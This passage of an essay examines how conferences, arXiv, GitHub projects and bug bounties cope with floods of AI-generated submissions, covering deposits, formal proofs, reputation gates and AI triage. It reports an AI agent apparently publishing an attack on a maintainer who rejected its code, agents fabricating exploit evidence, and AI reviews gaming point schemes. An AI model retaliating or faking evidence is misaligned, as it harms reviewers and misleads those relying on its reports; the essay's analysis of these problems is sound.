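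Authors would also deposit perhaps 10 points per paper and get them back if the paper is accepted or counts as a "fair attempt". Judging whether a paper is a fair attempt should be easier than judging whether to accept it, because the paired panels at NeurIPS agreed most often about clear rejections.

People earn the 10-point deposit by reviewing instead of putting up money, so a poor student can raise it as easily as a rich professor if both have time to review. But the deposit doesn't necessarily make authors do as much reviewing as their papers use. Each paper's three reviewers earn 3 points in total, and authors lose 10 points when they forfeit a deposit, so the points earned and lost balance only if authors forfeit the deposit on 30% of papers. If they forfeit less often, points pile up unless people spend them on other things or the points expire, as Zhong suggests they could. An author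 whose papers always pass the bar can also reuse the same 10 points indefinitely without reviewing again. Zhong describes a rival scheme for journals, by Francia, Gallinucci and Golfarelli (2026), that ties submitting more closely to reviewing, because authors earn tokens mainly by reviewing and spend them to submit.

Careless reviewing is an obvious way to collect points. Zhong would let a paper's other reviewers and its area chair vote to deduct them, with a right of appeal, but judging reviews takes up the time of the people the scheme is meant to relieve. Reviews written by AI are a bigger threat. If a model can write a passable review in a minute, a point takes almost no effort to earn, and requiring points no longer deters anyone from submitting. Zhong relies on the same votes and a cap on how many reviews can earn points. The cap limits how many points such reviews can earn, but the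 votes work only if people can recognise a plausible, empty review.

Newcomers start with no points, so Zhong would give them some, along with a protection period in which a few submissions are fully refundable. ARR's figures are a strong argument against giving newcomers many points, since people without a record sent more than a third of the papers. People could also open new accounts to collect the starting points again, unless the platform checks identities. In the journal scheme, a mentor can give tokens to a beginner, which encourages beginners to offer false co-authorship in return. Zhong bans transfers and sales for this sort of reason. No conference seems to have tried the full system, and Zhong offers no experimental results.

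### Making the claim easy to check

Finding a flaw in a large program can take weeks, but a reviewer can confirm it in minutes by running a short program that exploits it. Submitters of code changes and papers can provide similar evidence. A contributor can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and a researcher can supply a script that recomputes the results from the data.

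Hashcash puzzles are also hard to solve and easy to check, but a solution shows only that a computer did some work. A working exploit shows that the reported flaw exists, provided the reviewer runs it properly. It therefore remains useful evidence even when exploits become easy to produce, whereas polished prose stopped being a useful signal once weak authors could produce it.

Suppose the earlier team of three gets 60 reports a week, spends five minutes running each exploit, and gives a one-hour full review only to reports whose exploit works. The work falls from 60 hours to 11 if 6 reports are valid, but only to 59 if 54 are. Even if a working exploit also halves the time for a full review, the team needs 32 hours to handle 54 valid reports and has 30.

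Bug bounties commonly ask for a *proof of concept*, meaning code or instructions that trigger the flaw, but there seem to be no published figures on how requiring one affects the reports a programme receives. Around the start of October 2026, Google gave up on filtering for part of its open source bounty and stopped taking reports about vulnerabilities in its products, because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*. Martin, writing for the security company Xint, argues that reports have become a commodity and that the valuable work is now validating and fixing flaws. A proof of concept helps with validation, but someone still has to write the fix.

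Agents can also fabricate evidence. A script can print a success message without attacking anything, attack a copy of the software that the agent has altered, or give the attacker powers that no real attacker would have. Triagers therefore need to run the script on their own clean copy, isolated in case the script is malicious, and check its assumptions. Even a script that triggers a real bug may not prove a vulnerability, since many of curl's reports describe real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

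A strict rule requiring a reproduction can also reject valid reports. Some flaws appear only when two processes happen to interfere with each other, and a user who saw a crash once may be unable to repeat it. AI agents make reproductions easier to write, so the rule probably excludes fewer people than it used to.

Asking submitters for evidence helps only if someone checks it. The ACL found that over 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference cited literature that doesn't exist. Looking up a reference usually takes a minute, and reviewers had already caught many other papers this way. But these papers passed peer review, and the organisers found them only during final checks. Checks this simple are better left to a computer, which can run them on every paper before a referee sees it.

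### A proof too long to read

The strongest checkable evidence comes from mathematics. In the programming language Lean, people or AI agents write out a proof in full detail, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). This year, Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. A reviewer can therefore infer much less about the author's effort from a formal proof than before, but still has just as good a reason to believe the theorem.

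On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

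Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then checked the proof in an exported form that couldn't run malicious code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on university servers, which also found no errors. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted it in five hours.

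The volunteers used several checkers because any one of them might contain a bug. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models found a number of such bugs in 2026, but has not seen an agent exploit one without being told to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

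People still had to check that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. This was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

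Some theorem statements are themselves very long. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines to state on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the classification's most exotic groups. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reviewer who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

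Submitters can save reviewers much of this work by putting the statement in a short file that relies only on Mathlib, as a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* suggests. Checking also takes computing power. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. A reviewer could reasonably ask the submitter to provide such a machine or a shorter proof.

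### Claims without a certificate

Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers shows how an organiser can reserve human review for work a machine can't do. People review each new problem, and a program checks the solutions. If 1,000 solutions arrive for 10 problems, people review only the 10 problems.

Mathlib itself can't work this way, because its maintainers care not only whether a theorem is true but also whether the contribution is general enough, duplicates existing material or has decent documentation. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman writes that AI-written contributions strain the maintainers' limited time even when the proofs are correct. One proposed solution is a separate library called "merely true", which would accept AI-generated mathematics without applying these other standards. This would spare Mathlib's reviewers some work, but anyone who later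 wanted to use the material would have to tidy it up.

Ordinary software has the same problem. A test can show that a new feature works, but the maintainers still have to decide whether to maintain it for ten years. A script can reproduce every number in a paper even if the paper's question wasn't worth asking. A proof can also appear well before people understand it. Two days after the Riemann proof came out, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and had only reduced the central inequality to thirteen unproved hypotheses.

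Policy arguments are even harder for a computer to certify. If a commenter writes that a draft rule would ruin small farms, an agency can ask for the figures and rerun the calculation, but someone must still judge whether the harm to those farms outweighs the benefit to everyone else.

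## Reputation, endorsement and bans

When a reviewer can't easily check a submission, the submitter's record is often the best evidence of its quality. A *reputation gate* gives access, priority or a larger quota according to a submitter's record or sponsor. A project might admit people whose earlier work it accepted, or strangers whom a trusted member vouches for. It can also let everyone in and suspend or permanently ban people who send bad submissions.

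### A record works like a deposit

A good record resembles the deposits in bug bounties, except that its owner paid for it in work. Suppose a careless submission saves its sender an effort g, reviewers notice the carelessness with probability q, and the sender then loses a record worth L. Taking care pays if

qL > g.

A record of past contributions restrains only people who have one and want to keep it. Suppose a regular contributor would give 200 hours of work to keep getting prompt reviews, and testing a patch properly takes two hours. If reviewers notice an untested patch 5% of the time, skipping the tests means an average loss equivalent to 10 hours of work, so testing is worthwhile. Someone with a new account has no record to lose and saves two hours by skipping the tests. A student who needs one merged patch for a job application is in nearly the same position, because the record stops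 mattering once the application is in.

People can also build a good record intending to sacrifice it for a single abuse. This is worthwhile whenever the abuse is worth more to them than the work of earning the record, so requiring a record protects reviewers better when one is harder to earn.

### One paper for unknown authors

ICLR's submission limits for 2027 are stricter for newcomers than for established researchers. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review, which roughly means no author who has published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. Newcomers can submit more papers with a qualified co-author, up to the limit of 20 that applies to everyone.

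The organisers based the newcomer rule on last year's data. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Even so, the organisers describe many of these submissions as excellent.

Suppose ICLR receives 1,000 papers, 800 of which have a committee member as an author, and accepts 256 (32%) of those 800. It desk-rejects 50 of the other 200 and accepts 24 of the remaining 150. Refusing all 200 would cut the number of papers referees review by about 16%, but the conference would lose 24 of its 280 accepted papers, or about 9%.

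The one-paper limit is much milder. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 80 in the example, had an author who had submitted several such papers. If they came in pairs, the limit would remove 40 papers, or 4% of all submissions, and authors would presumably hold back the weaker paper in each pair. ICLR expects far more papers without a qualified author in 2027, so the limit may remove a larger share then.

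Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper limit last year. Many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high because junior researchers can't always control which papers their professor joins, and a lower limit introduced at short notice might have hurt them.

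This limit also curbs a problem that the newcomer rule creates. A newcomer with five papers can submit all five if each has a qualified co-author, so qualified people can now lend their names to work they had no part in. ICLR acknowledges this risk of "gift authorships" and asks people to report them. Under the limit, a professor with three papers of their own could lend their name to at most 17 more. Zhong suspected that author caps make teams leave contributors off their papers, while ICLR's newcomer rule gives teams a reason to add people who contributed nothing. Both practices mislead readers about who did the work.

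ICLR acknowledges that the newcomer rule also applies to experienced researchers from other fields and to junior researchers with several good papers that careless referees rejected earlier.

An older ICLR policy, which works as a mild penalty, is to publish authors' names at the end of reviewing, even on rejected papers. People who hope for a career in the field may hesitate to submit a bad paper that will stay public under their names, but the policy gives less pause to those who only want one line on a CV.

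### Endorsement at arXiv

arXiv asks for a sponsor. A new author needs an endorsement before posting a first paper in a category, and an email address at a university or research institute used to be enough to get one automatically in most cases. Since January 21, 2026, the address has not been enough by itself. In mathematics, for example, arXiv's *Math Endorsement* explains that automatic endorsement may go to authors who have both an institutional address and a paper on arXiv that a co-author submitted. Other newcomers must find an established author in the field to vouch for them.

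The research institute Data & Society has argued for this kind of change. A colleague who knows the work can vouch for its reasoning, while an institutional email address shows only that somebody has a university account.

arXiv expects endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject, but not to referee it. arXiv can suspend the right to endorse, so endorsers have something to lose, though probably not much, because most researchers would hardly miss that right.

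Some endorsers do more than the rules require. Monperrus, for example, asks new authors for the complete draft, skims it, and runs it through an automated AI review, because reading every paper in depth takes too long. Part of the work has therefore moved from arXiv's moderators to its established authors. If vetting a newcomer takes an endorser 30 minutes and saves a moderator 10 minutes on each later paper, the total time falls only if the newcomer would otherwise have sent more than three. But endorsers far outnumber moderators, so even a larger total may be easier to manage.

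People outside universities are least likely to know an endorser. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes telling arXiv about a disability, asking for an accommodation, and being told "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher had proposed a provisional route in which arXiv's own staff would review such papers. That would be fairer to people without contacts, but it would return the work to the staff, whom endorsement is meant to protect.

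### A year's ban for unchecked output

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a language model writes for them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes Dietterich's announcement. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover remark from the model to its user, arXiv bars the author from posting for a year. After that, it will take the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

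arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) a slightly softer version in July. Suspended authors can apply for reinstatement, arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. All co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to appear on the paper. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted the paper, though it might suspend that person as well.

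Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban. He pointed to a study by Zhao and colleagues, which found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025 and estimated that thousands of manuscripts with such references would appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. At two hours each, 3,000 cases a year would take 6,000 hours, the work of more than three full-time employees. If arXiv pursued only a few cases, authors might decide the risk was too small to worry about.

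Workload seems a more serious problem than deterrence. Looking up 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes. An author who would give 100 hours of work to avoid a year's ban should check them if the risk of a ban is above roughly 0.7%. Even if only one unchecked paper in ten contains an invented reference, arXiv would need to catch just 7% of those papers and ban their authors to make checking worthwhile. This holds for people who depend on arXiv, but not for somebody who wants to post one paper and never return, or for authors who have no idea how likely arXiv is to catch them.

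Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills. But a competent paper mill can have an agent check every reference before submitting. The Next Web notes that the rule catches authors who haven't read their own papers, but not those whose papers are fluent and wrong. Sigurðsson expects arXiv's quality-control tools in general to be useful only briefly, because the models change and authors adapt.

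### Who may open a pull request

Until February 2026, public projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting open source code, had few lasting ways to limit who could send them changes. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two new ones. Maintainers can turn off pull requests (proposed changes to the code) completely, or accept them only from *collaborators*, people with permission to change the code directly.

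The collaborator setting is awkward as a reputation gate because a promising outsider who has sent three good fixes can't send a fourth unless the maintainers also give them write access, which is a much bigger decision. In June, GitHub introduced a middle way, described in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). A project can limit how many pull requests each outsider has open, and list trusted people who can exceed the limit without getting write access. Drafts don't count towards the limit. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its projects. Maintainers also see each contributor's role in the list of pull requests, so they can easily look at familiar people first.

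GitHub wants to replace the manual bypass list with automatic signals. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* suggests using a previously merged pull request in the same project, the age of the account, or membership of an organisation. A merged pull request is the best of these, because a reviewer judged the work. Account age shows hardly anything about quality, and anybody can open 50 accounts and wait for them to age.

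The same post quotes maintainers who like the limits. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, which makes software for building agents, is more willing to review a pull request when its author hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. That willingness matters when reviewers are volunteers. But GitHub chose the quotations to promote its own feature and gives no figures from before and after the limits were introduced. The limits also don't stop somebody from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects, a gap GitHub says it is looking into.

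Godot, an open source game engine, restricts what newcomers can submit rather than how much. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) defines a new contributor as someone with three or fewer merged pull requests. New contributors can fix bugs and improve documentation, but they need a maintainer's permission before they add a feature or substantially reorganise existing code. This limits the submissions that take longest to review, while newcomers can still earn trust through bug fixes and documentation.

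### Ghostty and Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, tried several of these approaches within a few months. In August 2025, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose any use of AI. By late January 2026, it accepted AI-assisted work only from maintainers or on problems the maintainers had already agreed to fix, and it permanently banned people who sent bad AI-generated code. Hashimoto called the policy "an anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one, and he and many of the other maintainers use AI daily.

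Disclosure alone was weak because people who honestly disclosed their AI use attracted extra scrutiny, while careless people could say nothing. A ban for bad work doesn't depend on honesty, but it can apply only after a maintainer has spent time on the submission.

Hashimoto's *Vouch* screens contributors before review. A project keeps a plain text file of usernames. Maintainers vouch for or denounce people by writing a comment, and the software updates the file. When a pull request arrives, the software checks whether its author is vouched for, denounced or unknown. The strict setting closes requests from everyone who isn't vouched for. A looser one blocks only denounced users, which lets in newcomers but also anyone with a new account. Each project decides how people earn a vouch and what it entitles them to.

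Projects can also read each other's lists, so someone who has earned trust in one can start work in another. A programmer known as rosslazer has combined the public lists into a single reputation index that gives more weight to vouches from popular projects (*Show HN*).

When projects share vouches, honest contributors don't have to start again at each one, but mistakes also spread. Suppose each of 20 projects has a 2% chance of vouching for a particular bad contributor. A project that relies on its own list runs a 2% risk, while one that accepts a vouch from any of the 20 runs a risk of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, if the mistakes are independent. Requiring vouches from two projects would cut this to about 6%, but would also keep out good people whom only one project knows. Shared denunciations are more dangerous to the individual, because one angry maintainer could shut somebody out of projects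 that have never seen their work.

Hashimoto describes Vouch as experimental, and there seem to be no published measurements of how many bad submissions it stops or how many good ones it turns away.

### Scoring bug reporters

Bug bounty platforms keep the most exact records, because a triager gives a verdict on every report. HackerOne awards 7 points for a report that leads to a fix and 0 for one that is informative but needs no fix. It deducts 5 points for a report that doesn't apply and 10 for spam. A reporter's average score is called *Signal*. A company can set a minimum Signal, and reporters below it get only a few trial reports.

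For someone whose reports are either valid or inapplicable, with a share p valid, the score is

7p − 5(1 − p) = 12p − 5.

A minimum of 0 therefore requires about 42% of reports to be valid, and a minimum of 1 requires 50%. The threshold is far lower if triagers close the invalid reports as informative. A reporter with 15% valid reports and 85% informative ones has a Signal of 1.05, which meets both minimums. That is roughly curl's recent mix of confirmed vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs. This kind of accuracy score restrains people who send nonsense but probably does little about plausible reports that take hours to assess.

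Scoring people by the share of their reports that are valid is much better than counting their valid reports. An agent that sends 1,000 reports and gets 50 right has more valid reports than almost any human, but has wasted 950 reviews. But an average means very little after one or two reports. A platform could correct for this by starting everyone with an imaginary record of one valid report in five. If s of a person's n real reports were valid, their estimated accuracy is then (s + 1)/(n + 5).

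The platform could use this estimate to give every reporter the same allowance of wasted time. If a programme will spend two hours monthly on each person's invalid reports, and an invalid report takes an hour, someone with estimated accuracy p can send 2/(1 − p) reports a month, rounded down.

| Valid reports so far | Estimated accuracy | Reports allowed per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| None sent yet | 20% | 2 |
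| 1 of 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 10 of 12 | 65% | 5 |
| 95 of 100 | 91% | 23 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 2 |

The newcomer can start submitting, the reliable expert hardly notices the limit, and the agent with 50 successes gets no more submissions than a beginner. The agent's owner can still open more accounts, as with any per-person rule. People can also keep their average high by submitting only trivial findings they are sure of, so the score should give more weight to serious flaws.

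### The patient attacker

Reputation gates work badly against someone willing to earn trust honestly for years. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful patches to it and gradually became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the following month after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should.

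Godot's threshold, Vouch and GitHub's bypass list would all have let Jia Tan through, because Jia Tan had a real record of contributions. Access to the servers targeted by the xz backdoor was worth far more than the two years of patches that built that record.

In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) adds the case of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages. Its malicious releases also came from the accounts of developers who were already trusted. Chiang argues that the new limits on outsiders address the volume of submissions but not the problem of trust. In Chiang's view, projects mainly lack code reviewers and proper access controls.

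This is right, although maintainers introduced most of these limits to save time, not to catch spies. The two cases mainly matter for deciding what contributors should get for a good record. Misplaced trust wastes a few hours if they get a quicker review or a larger quota, but it can be disastrous if they get an exemption from review or the power to publish a release alone. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, was cautious when setting up the limits for GRASS, an open source mapping program, and left the bypass list empty, which means the limit will still apply if someone hijacks a regular contributor's account.

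AI may also reduce the human effort needed to earn trust under a false identity. Keeping up one such identity and sending useful patches for two years used to take a person's time. An agent could probably maintain dozens, all sending useful patches until their owner decided to exploit the trust they had earned.

### Who bears an agent's reputation?

Ordinary agents can also build a record quickly. Suppose a project admits agents and trusts anybody with more than three merged pull requests. If an agent's small fixes cost $1 each and maintainers merge one in ten, the agent needs about 40 attempts, or $40, to get four merges. At half an hour per review, the maintainers spend 20 hours on those attempts, so the project bears most of the burden of building the agent's reputation. A merge also distinguishes a contributor less than it used to, because merges are more common. According to GitHub,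 developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge over 90 million a month.

It is unclear who or what an agent's record describes, because the same account may run on a different model or under different instructions next month. The agent has no career to protect, and its owner can replace the account in minutes.

The Matplotlib incident shows how unequal the reputational stakes can be. After Scott Shambaugh turned down an AI agent's contribution, the agent apparently published an attack on Shambaugh under a name that couldn't easily be connected to a person. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, thinks the agent was probably running on somebody's own computer with OpenClaw, a program for operating agents. Losing the account would hardly have harmed that person. Shambaugh was writing under a real name, and the trouble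 continued when the news site Ars Technica retracted an article because its writer's AI tool had invented quotations from Shambaugh.

Here the reviewer had more to lose than the submitter, whereas a reputation gate relies on the opposite. Public denunciations carry a similar risk. A maintainer who adds an agent's account to Vouch's list and gives a reason has openly criticised the agent, and its anonymous owner can have it reply at any length.

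The most workable answer is probably to attach the record to the person or company that runs the agent. GitHub's limit already does this in part, because pull requests that an agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit. RedMonk reports that maintainers objected in 2025 when issues written with GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, appeared under the human user's name with no AI label. Their objection was reasonable, since they couldn't filter those issues out. For reputation, though, the human's name is the right one to show, ideally with an AI label beside it.

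Many projects take the same view of responsibility. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with a policy on AI. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted work and 22% discourage it. Only 51% require contributors to disclose AI use, but 74% require a human to be involved, usually someone who has read the code and can explain it. The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, exclude autonomous agents for this reason, and Godot bans their accounts automatically. Hora and Robbes did not examine whether contributors obey the policies. Their keyword search may also have missed rules in the other 882 projects.

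Naming a responsible human helps only if the name is real and the person cares about their reputation. A security company that sells its agents' findings has a reputation to protect, so a bounty platform could reasonably keep one record for the company that covers all its agents. An anonymous person with a new email address has no reputation to lose, so a project could ask them for a deposit or a sponsor instead.

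### What newcomers lose

A reputation gate can't distinguish a gifted newcomer from a careless one, because neither has a record. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and gives this as the reason for making the restrictions optional.

Newcomers may also get less help than before. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source, describes a study of 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop. Maintainers closed about 98% of them without merging, most often without giving a reason. Skipping the explanation saves time on junk, but an honest beginner whose pull request is closed this way doesn't learn what was wrong with it.

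The ICLR example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If three referees spend four hours each on a paper, the 150 fully reviewed papers without a qualified author take 1,800 hours and produce 24 acceptances. That is 75 hours of reviewing per accepted paper, twice the 37.5 hours for other authors. Excluding all newcomers' papers would give each of the remaining 800 papers another two and a quarter hours of attention, which seems a small gain for the loss of 24 good papers. The one-paper limit would save about 360 hours and lose roughly five acceptances, or fewer if authors choose well, and everyone could still submit a paper.

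In open source, the lost newcomers also matter because future reviewers come from among them. A project that turns away 100 newcomers, each of whom would have taken five hours of review and mentoring, saves 500 hours. A maintainer who gives 100 hours a year for five years also contributes 500 hours, so if more than one of the 100 would have become such a maintainer, the gate eventually loses the project more reviewing time than it saves. If agents and casual contributors raise the number turned away to 1,000, still with only one future maintainer among them, the gate saves 5,000 hours and loses 500. Whether the same rule makes sense can therefore change from year to year.

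Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that maintainers used to label easy problems "good first issue", and ambitious young engineers would solve them and sometimes stay. Now, he said, the label brings a flood of AI-generated code within 24 hours. The Godot Foundation says that reviewing is tedious, and that volunteers put up with it partly because they are teaching somebody who may later help them. They have much less reason to explain a mistake to an AI agent that won't remember it.

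Godot's compromise, which lets newcomers start with bug fixes, keeps this route open. But small fixes are also the easiest work for agents, so three merged fixes no longer show that someone has learned the codebase. A short conversation about the change might be better evidence. Spending ten minutes with each of 1,000 newcomers would take a maintainer 167 hours, compared with 5,000 for reviewing and mentoring them all. Some newcomers would have an agent write their answers, and nervous beginners might do worse than people who bluff confidently. But if the conversations find the one person who would have stayed for five years, the project gains three times the hours they took.

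## AI triage

*AI triage* is the use of a language model to sort, summarise, reject or rank submissions before a person sees them. Reputation gates filter submissions by sender because people take too long to judge the work. A model can read a submission in minutes for a dollar or two, so it can assess the work itself, even when the author is unknown. Unlike the program that checks a formal proof, the model can reject good work or pass bad work, and its mistakes do more damage the more decisions people leave to it.

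### From summaries to rejections

The most modest use is summarising submissions and grouping duplicates. If 100 bug reports describe 40 different bugs, grouping them leaves 40 assessments instead of 100. But the model may put two different bugs in one group, and the triager may then fix only one of them. *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu's account of triage at the software company Splunk, describes rules to prevent this. They treat reports as duplicates only if they share both a root cause and the operation that the bug affects. An agency could group identical public comments similarly.

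A reviewer can also use a model for advice, such as a list of possible errors in a paper. The reviewer still reads the paper, so bad advice mostly wastes time, though it may sway someone who is tired or doesn't know the subject well.

A model that only orders the queue, without removing anything, can still keep some items from being reviewed. If 60 items arrive each week and the team has time for 30, those the model keeps ranking in the bottom half never get a review. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested how well eight language models rate the severity of flaws in 240 reports from the bug bounty platform Huntr, for which the company and the researcher had already agreed on a rating. The models' errors followed a pattern, and the suspected cause is the language of bounty reports, in which a phrase like "could lead to remote code execution" suggests urgency.

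Random errors would mostly swap reports of similar severity. Systematic errors are worse. If dramatic wording adds two points on a ten-point scale, a flaw that deserves a 6 ranks above a plainly described one that deserves a 7.5, and an agent can add dramatic wording to every report it sends.

The last use is rejecting submissions without human review. This saves the most time, but nobody will notice a wrong rejection unless the submitter complains or someone checks the rejections later.

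### Detecting AI is a poor way to judge quality

Rejecting whatever an AI detector flags would be a poor substitute for judging quality. At *Organization Science*, a rule that rejected every abstract with an AI score above 30% would have removed about 1,190 of the 4,715 papers submitted since ChatGPT's release. That includes a third of the papers that editors desk-rejected, but editors would still have had to find the other 1,500 themselves. The rule would also have removed about 55 of the 484 papers that editors invited authors to revise. Once it was in place, authors would learn to disguise their AI writing, and it would catch even fewer papers. Detection makes even less sense for bug reports, because a flaw is just as dangerous if an AI agent found it.

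Asking authors to disclose their use of AI can distort quality judgments too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no sign that AI reviewers penalised papers for disclosing AI assistance. But some penalised papers that disclosed that an agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalised papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work. A conference that requires disclosure and then shows the statement to an AI reviewer penalises authors for being honest. It could easily avoid this by removing the statement before the model reads the paper.

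### Why a filter can't cap the queue

Suppose 1,000 bug reports arrive, of which 50 are valid, and a filter correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It passes 45 of the valid reports and 95 of the 950 invalid ones. The triagers review 140 reports instead of 1,000 and lose 5 valid ones, which seems a good trade-off.

If agents send 10,000 reports containing the same 50 valid ones, the filter still passes 45 of those, but it also passes 995 invalid reports. The triagers now have 1,040 to review, more than they would have had in the first case without a filter. If they reviewed only 140, chosen at random, they would find about 6 valid reports instead of 45. To keep the queue at 140 without losing more valid reports, the filter would need to reject 99% of the invalid ones. A filter therefore shortens the queue but doesn't cap its length, and it works best alongside something that reduces submissions,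 such as a quota or a deposit.

When most submissions are good, the same filter hardly helps. If 54 of 60 reports are valid, as in the earlier abundance example, the filter passes about 49 reports. The team saves 11 hours of reviewing, but half of that comes from rejecting valid reports.

These base rates make published accuracy figures hard to interpret. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) trained models to pick out the exploitable cases among reports of possible flaws in Node.js packages. At a setting where 80% of the reports it picked were exploitable, the best model found 99.2% of the exploitable ones. If half of the test reports were exploitable, the model must also have picked about a quarter of the harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 reports with 50 exploitable ones, the same model would pick about 285, of which only 17% would be exploitable. The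 paper recommends using such a model to order reports, not to replace manual validation.

Public test data can also be misleading. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected all 9,942 publicly disclosed reports on HackerOne and found that 8,542 (86%) were valid, presumably because companies prefer to publish reports of real flaws. At curl, only 15–16% of reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities, so a program that called every report valid would be right 86% of the time on the public data but wrong about most reports at curl.

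### One company's bug bounty

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* gives the most detailed figures from a working bug bounty. Elastic, which makes search software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. HackerOne's AI screens them first. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude then assesses each remaining report in eight stages, which include checking who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the same access legitimately. A second AI review makes its own assessment of the report before it receives the agent's conclusion. If the claim looks worth testing, the system tries to reproduce it on an isolated machine that shuts down after 30 minutes.

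AI triage costs about $2 for a typical report, and a person still makes the final decision. Elastic's engineers used to spend 30 to 60 minutes on each report, so 1,390 reports would take them roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. If the agent's analysis lets them decide in ten minutes, the same reports would take about 230 hours.

The system agreed with past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. A program that rejected every report could also score high, because most reports to Elastic turn out to need no action. If people rejected 80% of reports, for example, that program would agree with them 80% of the time. The 764 reports probably also overlap with the 3,300 that Elastic used to tune its rules, which would inflate the score. Elastic expects performance on new reports to matter more but hasn't published those results yet.

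Five rounds of tuning raised the accuracy of Elastic's AI triage system from 75% to 84% on a sample of 300 past reports. Precision, the share of recommended reports that people had accepted, rose from 52% to 68%. Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports that the system missed, and that share can't be calculated from accuracy and precision alone. It would be about 12% if 30% of the sample was valid, and about 32% if 25% was. This would be the most important figure if Elastic ever let the system reject reports by itself, which the company currently refuses to do and advises others against.

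Elastic found it hardest to stop the system from adopting the submitter's framing. In over 30% of analyses, early versions repeated the report's language without checking it. Telling the model how often Elastic had accepted each type of report improved accuracy more than any other change. This is sensible, but a real flaw then needs better evidence to get through if most reports of its type are invalid.

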